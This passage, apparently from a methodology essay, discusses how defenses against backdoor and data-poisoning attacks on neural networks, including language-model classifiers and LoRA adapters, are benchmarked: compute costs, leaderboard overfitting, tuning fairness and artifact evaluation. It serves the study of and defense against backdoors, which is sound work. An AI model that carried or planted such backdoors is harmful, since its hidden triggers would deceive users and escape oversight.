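The strongest objection to these rules is the computing time they require. Abad and colleagues needed 170 days of computing time, mostly for single runs at default settings. Five runs per configuration would have multiplied that time by five, and trying five settings per defense could have multiplied it by five again.

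A single paper needs much less compute. The invented experiment needs 20 trained models, which take about 17 hours to train. Each defense needs 25 runs on the BadNets models to choose a setting and 15 more on the other models. If the two baselines are as fast as the new defense, these runs add 12 hours, bringing the total to about 29 hours on one GPU. With one model per attack and no clean models, the same comparison would take just under five hours. This sixfold increase is manageable on CIFAR-10 but could be impractical on ImageNet-1K.

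Researchers can also use the same compute budget to run fewer configurations more times. The 2,798 runs in Abad and colleagues' study would have been enough for about 560 configurations with five runs each, at the expense of dropping four-fifths of the conditions, many of which differed only in poisoning rate or architecture. One run per condition is reasonable for a survey of where defenses break, but not for a claim that one defense beats another by three points.

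A public baseline list could save much of this work if it included the attacked models. Percentages alone are not enough because testing a new defense on different models is a different task, as fine-pruning's two BadNets results suggest. If the 20 models and baseline results from the invented experiment were archived, the next group could test its own defense on the same models in about four hours.

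### Tuning to the leaderboard

Once everyone reports results on the same list, authors have a reason to tune their defenses to it. Raghuram and colleagues raise this concern about competitions such as TrojAI, where participants can tune on models known to be clean and on models known to be poisoned in the same or similar ways as the test models. They say this is arguably a supervised defense. They also point out that a defender with models known to be clean might not need a defense, since they could use one of those models.

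PICCOLO scored 81% on TrojAI's sentiment classifiers but 5% or less on Yan and colleagues' default SST-2 models, and a leaderboard entry would have shown only the first result. The gap doesn't prove that PICCOLO was tuned to the competition, because the two sets of models differed in other ways.

Even without a competition, researchers who work with a well-known public dataset can gradually build knowledge of its test data into their methods. Arp and colleagues warn of this and recommend adding more recent data. The organizers of a backdoor leaderboard could keep some attacks secret, run the submitted defenses themselves, and replace the secret attacks every year or so, publishing the old ones so that others could check the results. This would take more work than a static list, and authors would have to wait for an independent check of their scores.

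Nobody has defined equal tuning effort. Testing five values per setting takes five runs for CLP, which has one setting, but 125 for ANP if a researcher tries every combination of its mask threshold, α and ε. Giving both defenses five runs would leave most of ANP's combinations untried. Authors should therefore report the number of runs and the amount of computation for each defense, so that readers can judge whether the comparison was fair.

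Abad and colleagues recommend default settings for a new defense when its competitors also use defaults. This would avoid this problem unless the defense's developers chose the defaults after looking at the same attacks, so they should fill in the rows on settings and selection rules for default values too.

### Signs of adoption in 2025 and 2026

More security researchers are submitting artifacts. *NDSS — Artifact Evaluation* gives these counts:

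| Year | Artifacts evaluated | Available | Functional | Results reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 38 | 36 | 36 | 26 (68%) |
| 2025 | 63 | 61 | 59 | 45 (71%) |
| 2026 | 114 | 112 | 97 | 70 (61%) |

The number of evaluated artifacts tripled in two years, but the share with reproduced results fell slightly. The code didn't necessarily get worse, because authors choose which badges to apply for, and a conference that attracts more submissions will probably receive some less polished ones. The table covers all of NDSS, and most of these artifacts don't involve backdoors.

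The strictest artifact rule, at USENIX Security, also applies to few backdoor defenses. In the survey by Abad and colleagues, USENIX Security published 14 of the 181 conference papers and only one of the 36 from 2025. NeurIPS published 45, more than any other venue, even without its 2025 papers. The NeurIPS checklist therefore matters more for this field than artifact rules do.

The NeurIPS checklist, introduced in 2021, hasn't guaranteed clear reporting. The ABL paper, published at NeurIPS that year, leaves unclear what its 10% poisoning rate means for clean-label attacks. The FST paper, published there in 2023, doesn't explain its α values.

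Recent backdoor papers vary in how well they report and repeat their training runs. Tajalli and colleagues (2026) gave a full training recipe and tested five seeds, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) followed up a misleading single-seed result with several seeds. But Pandey and Ye (2025) trained only one backdoored model per dataset, and Yan and colleagues (2025) didn't say how many models they used to calculate each percentage. These four papers are too few to show a trend. Tajalli also co-wrote the paper by Abad and colleagues, so the first example may reflect one group's habits rather than a wider change.

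There is some evidence of a trend for one rule. Abad and colleagues found that more authors had begun to discuss what their defense does to a model without a backdoor, though often vaguely. The survey covers only papers published before its recommendations, so it can't show whether the recommendations had any effect.

General advice still cites the older list of pitfalls by Arp and colleagues. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reading it before designing an experiment and calls this a better use of a week than more tuning. This recommendation shows that the list is still current, but not that researchers follow it.

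Conference policies on reruns are inconsistent. USENIX invited replication papers in 2026, including studies of why a result fails to replicate. It dropped that category for 2027 but still accepts papers that systematically review and test earlier work. NeurIPS lists negative results as a type of contribution in its 2026 reviewing guidelines, so a paper showing only that an older defense fails when rerun may now have a better chance at NeurIPS.

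Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) write in *Position Paper: Living Artifacts Enabling Vertical Progress in Cybersecurity Research* that artifact evaluation has made code better and more available but has not yet led to more reuse. They propose "living artifacts" that run readily on public research infrastructure and that others can extend in new versions. A shared collection of attacked models, with new attacks and training recipes added over time, would suit this approach.
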